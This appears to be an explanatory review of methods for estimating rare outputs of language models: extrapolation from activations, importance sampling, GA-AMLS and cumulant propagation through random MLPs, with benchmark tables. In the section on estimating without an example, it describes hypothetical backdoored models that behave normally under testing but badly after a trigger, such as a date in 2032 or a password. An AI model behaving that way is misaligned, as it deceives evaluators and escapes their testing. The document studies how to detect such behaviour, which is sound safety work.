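Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to the logits or final activations, and computes how much of that distribution's probability lies where the target has the highest logit. It doesn't search for inputs that trigger the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit for each input. It fits a normal distribution to these differences and estimates the probability that the difference reaches zero. (The version in the experiments used a slightly different formula with nearly the same tail.)

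This fails if the differences have heavy tails. Suppose they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The table compares its tail with that of a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Standard deviations from the mean to zero | Gaussian estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.18% |
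| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.029% |
| 20 | 3 × 10^−89 | 8 in 10 million |

The Gaussian estimate is nearly right at two standard deviations, where data are plentiful. In the last row, where 65,536 samples would usually contain no occurrences of the event, it is wrong by more than 80 powers of ten. More data would not reduce this error, because the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation are already correct.

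Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps more of the observed shape:

1. Collect the final activations of n ordinary inputs, just before the linear map (the unembedding) that turns them into logits.
2. Whiten them, which means applying a linear map that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the model returns the target. Under a Gaussian, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target.
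4. Split each activation into a part a along that vector's direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and compute the fraction of the combinations for which the model returns the target.

QLD makes 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, which matches the number of real samples used to compute the true probabilities. For each b, the suitable values of a satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so QLD can sort the values of a and count how many qualify instead of checking every artificial activation.

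Combining the parts helps only if both must be somewhat unusual to produce the target. If the output depended on *a* alone, the 4.3 billion combinations would contain only 65,536 different values of *a*.

QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, while whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b are each near 0 on most inputs, but each jumps to +5 or −5, equally often, on one input in 1,000. If the target requires both to be +5, QLD's estimate is (1/2,000)², or one in 4 million. If the two jumps never occur on the same input, the true probability is zero. If they always occur together but with independent signs, it is one in 4,000. In both cases, a and b are uncorrelated.

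### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, a proper scoring rule. The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

Because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring, and fitted a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution. After this correction, a method that always returns zero scores as well as the best constant guess.

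Both importance samplers did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. ITGIS was best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The results varied considerably across input distributions.

GLD was barely better than a constant guess. The exponent c can correct even an error of 80 powers of ten if it follows a consistent pattern across tokens, so GLD's errors must have been irregular as well as large.

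The correction recalibrates each method using the true answers, much as Platt scaling does for a probe. It removes consistent bias, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones. Parulekar and Liu object that anyone who needs such a method doesn't have the true answers. One could fit the correction on tokens common enough to count directly, but applying it to much rarer ones would itself be an extrapolation.

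### The ranking without the correction

Parulekar and Liu repeated the benchmark with uncorrected estimates and a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. The symmetric version of this loss is about 3 for an estimate ten times too high or too low. For an estimate of zero, the loss is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, and about 3,400 if the true probability is one in 100,000.

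They also introduced a new method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 ordinary activations, whitened as in QLD. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
2. Discard the lowest 60% and copy the rest until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy by 900 small random steps that favour activations with high density under a fitted prior. Reject any step that takes the score below the current cutoff.
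4. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived each round.

If 40% survive each round, 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion. This takes much more computation than QLD.

The table gives the average symmetric loss for two of the eight input distributions.

| Model and inputs | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, hexadecimal | 118 | 539 | 53 | 35 |
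| 1 layer, Python with colon | 127 | 279 | 58 | 6 |
| 2 layers, hexadecimal | 137 | 1,141 | 66 | 273 |
| 2 layers, Python with colon | 361 | 556 | 48 | 13 |
| 4 layers, hexadecimal | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |
| 4 layers, Python with colon | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers in every row, because the samplers often found no triggering input and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made QLD worse in the original experiments, so the missing correction may not explain the whole change.

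The extrapolation methods are still far from accurate. For the four-layer model on Python inputs, GA-AMLS has the same average loss as it would if every estimate were wrong by a factor of 55. For QLD, the factor is about 360. A few very bad estimates can dominate these averages, so typical errors are probably smaller.

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this is because the activations remain heavy-tailed after whitening. QLD did better than GA-AMLS under a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so the best method depends on which error is more harmful.

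The prior in GA-AMLS gives every whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. With a Gaussian prior instead, the median loss in tuning was about five times as high, which is direct evidence that Gaussian tails are too light for these activations. But the Student-t prior caused some severe underestimates, particularly on the hexadecimal inputs, and it assumes independence just as QLD does.

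Counting errors in the reference values don't explain these differences. A probability of one in a billion gives only about four hits in 2^32 inputs, so a reference value that small has a standard error of about 48%. The methods' errors varied by much more than this from token to token.

### Estimating without an example

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the organisation where Wu and Hilton did their work, argues for extrapolation despite its lower scores in the original test. Its argument is roughly as follows:

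1. Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds an input that triggers the output.
2. Finding such an input can be infeasible even when its probability is easy to estimate.
3. Extrapolation doesn't need such an input, so it can work where importance sampling can't.

The main example for the second premise is SHA-256, a standard function that turns its input into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a network computes this function, and we want the probability that the first 100 output bits are all zero. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces this. But if we treat the bits as independent fair coin flips, we get an estimate of 2^−100, which should be close to the truth if the inputs are varied enough.

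The practical concern is that a model may behave well under testing and badly later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write an input that triggers the change. If an extrapolated estimate of the probability of bad behavior is a differentiable function of the weights, training could lower it without anyone finding such an input. Lowering an importance sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to training on the bad inputs that the sampling has found.

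The objection is that ordinary activations may contain no evidence about the trigger. Suppose two networks have the same unembedding and behave identically, except that one returns the target whenever the input contains a password, which happens once in 100 million inputs. The password will almost certainly not occur in 65,536 ordinary inputs, so both networks produce the same activations on them. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS use only these activations and the final step that turns them into logits, so their estimates can't reflect the difference in the true probabilities.

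In the hash example, the assumption that the bits are independent comes from knowing how SHA-256 works. A few thousand samples couldn't establish independence for an unfamiliar network. The argument therefore shows that a rare output's probability can be estimated without an example of that output, but not that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations is enough to do so.

An extrapolated estimate is also harder to verify. Importance sampling provides triggering inputs that anyone can run through the model. The activations that GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any input, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, so part of the estimated probability may come from activations the network never produces.

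The Center concedes that better samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS. Its researchers were more interested in extrapolation, so they didn't try these samplers. The benchmark is also much simpler than the problem that motivates it. It covers single-token outputs, which a filter could block, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens.

### Using the weights instead of samples

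A method that analyses the weights could, in principle, tell the two password networks apart. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in this direction for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices with simple non-linear functions.

The method tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

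1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which has independent standard normal coordinates.
2. At each weight matrix, compute the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. At each non-linear function, approximate the new cumulants with a series expansion.
4. For a rare event, end with a function that returns 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability of the event.

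For the toy unit, the same kind of calculation gives a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68 without running any inputs, but these two numbers aren't enough to estimate the tail. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 8 with a probability of about 10^−19, while the true probability is 8 × 10^−9.

Wu and colleagues tested rare-event estimation on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, using about as much computation as running 5,695 sampled inputs. The relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, where counting occurrences among samples would be less accurate than guessing zero. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives down to about two in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

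One alternative was a Gaussian with its mean and variance estimated from samples, much like GLD. Computing the mean and variance from the weights instead made little difference, so most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples improved the results, and computing it from the weights improved them further.

These networks are much easier to analyse than a trained language model, because the inputs are exactly Gaussian by design and each unit adds up many randomly weighted numbers, which keeps its distribution close to Gaussian. The error also grows with depth. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs.

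Wu and colleagues conjecture that analysing a network's mechanisms can always match sampling, provided one also knows how training produced the weights. They expect trained networks to require this knowledge because the weights combine randomness with structure that training has selected. If that structure included a password check, a method that treated all the weights as random would probably miss it.
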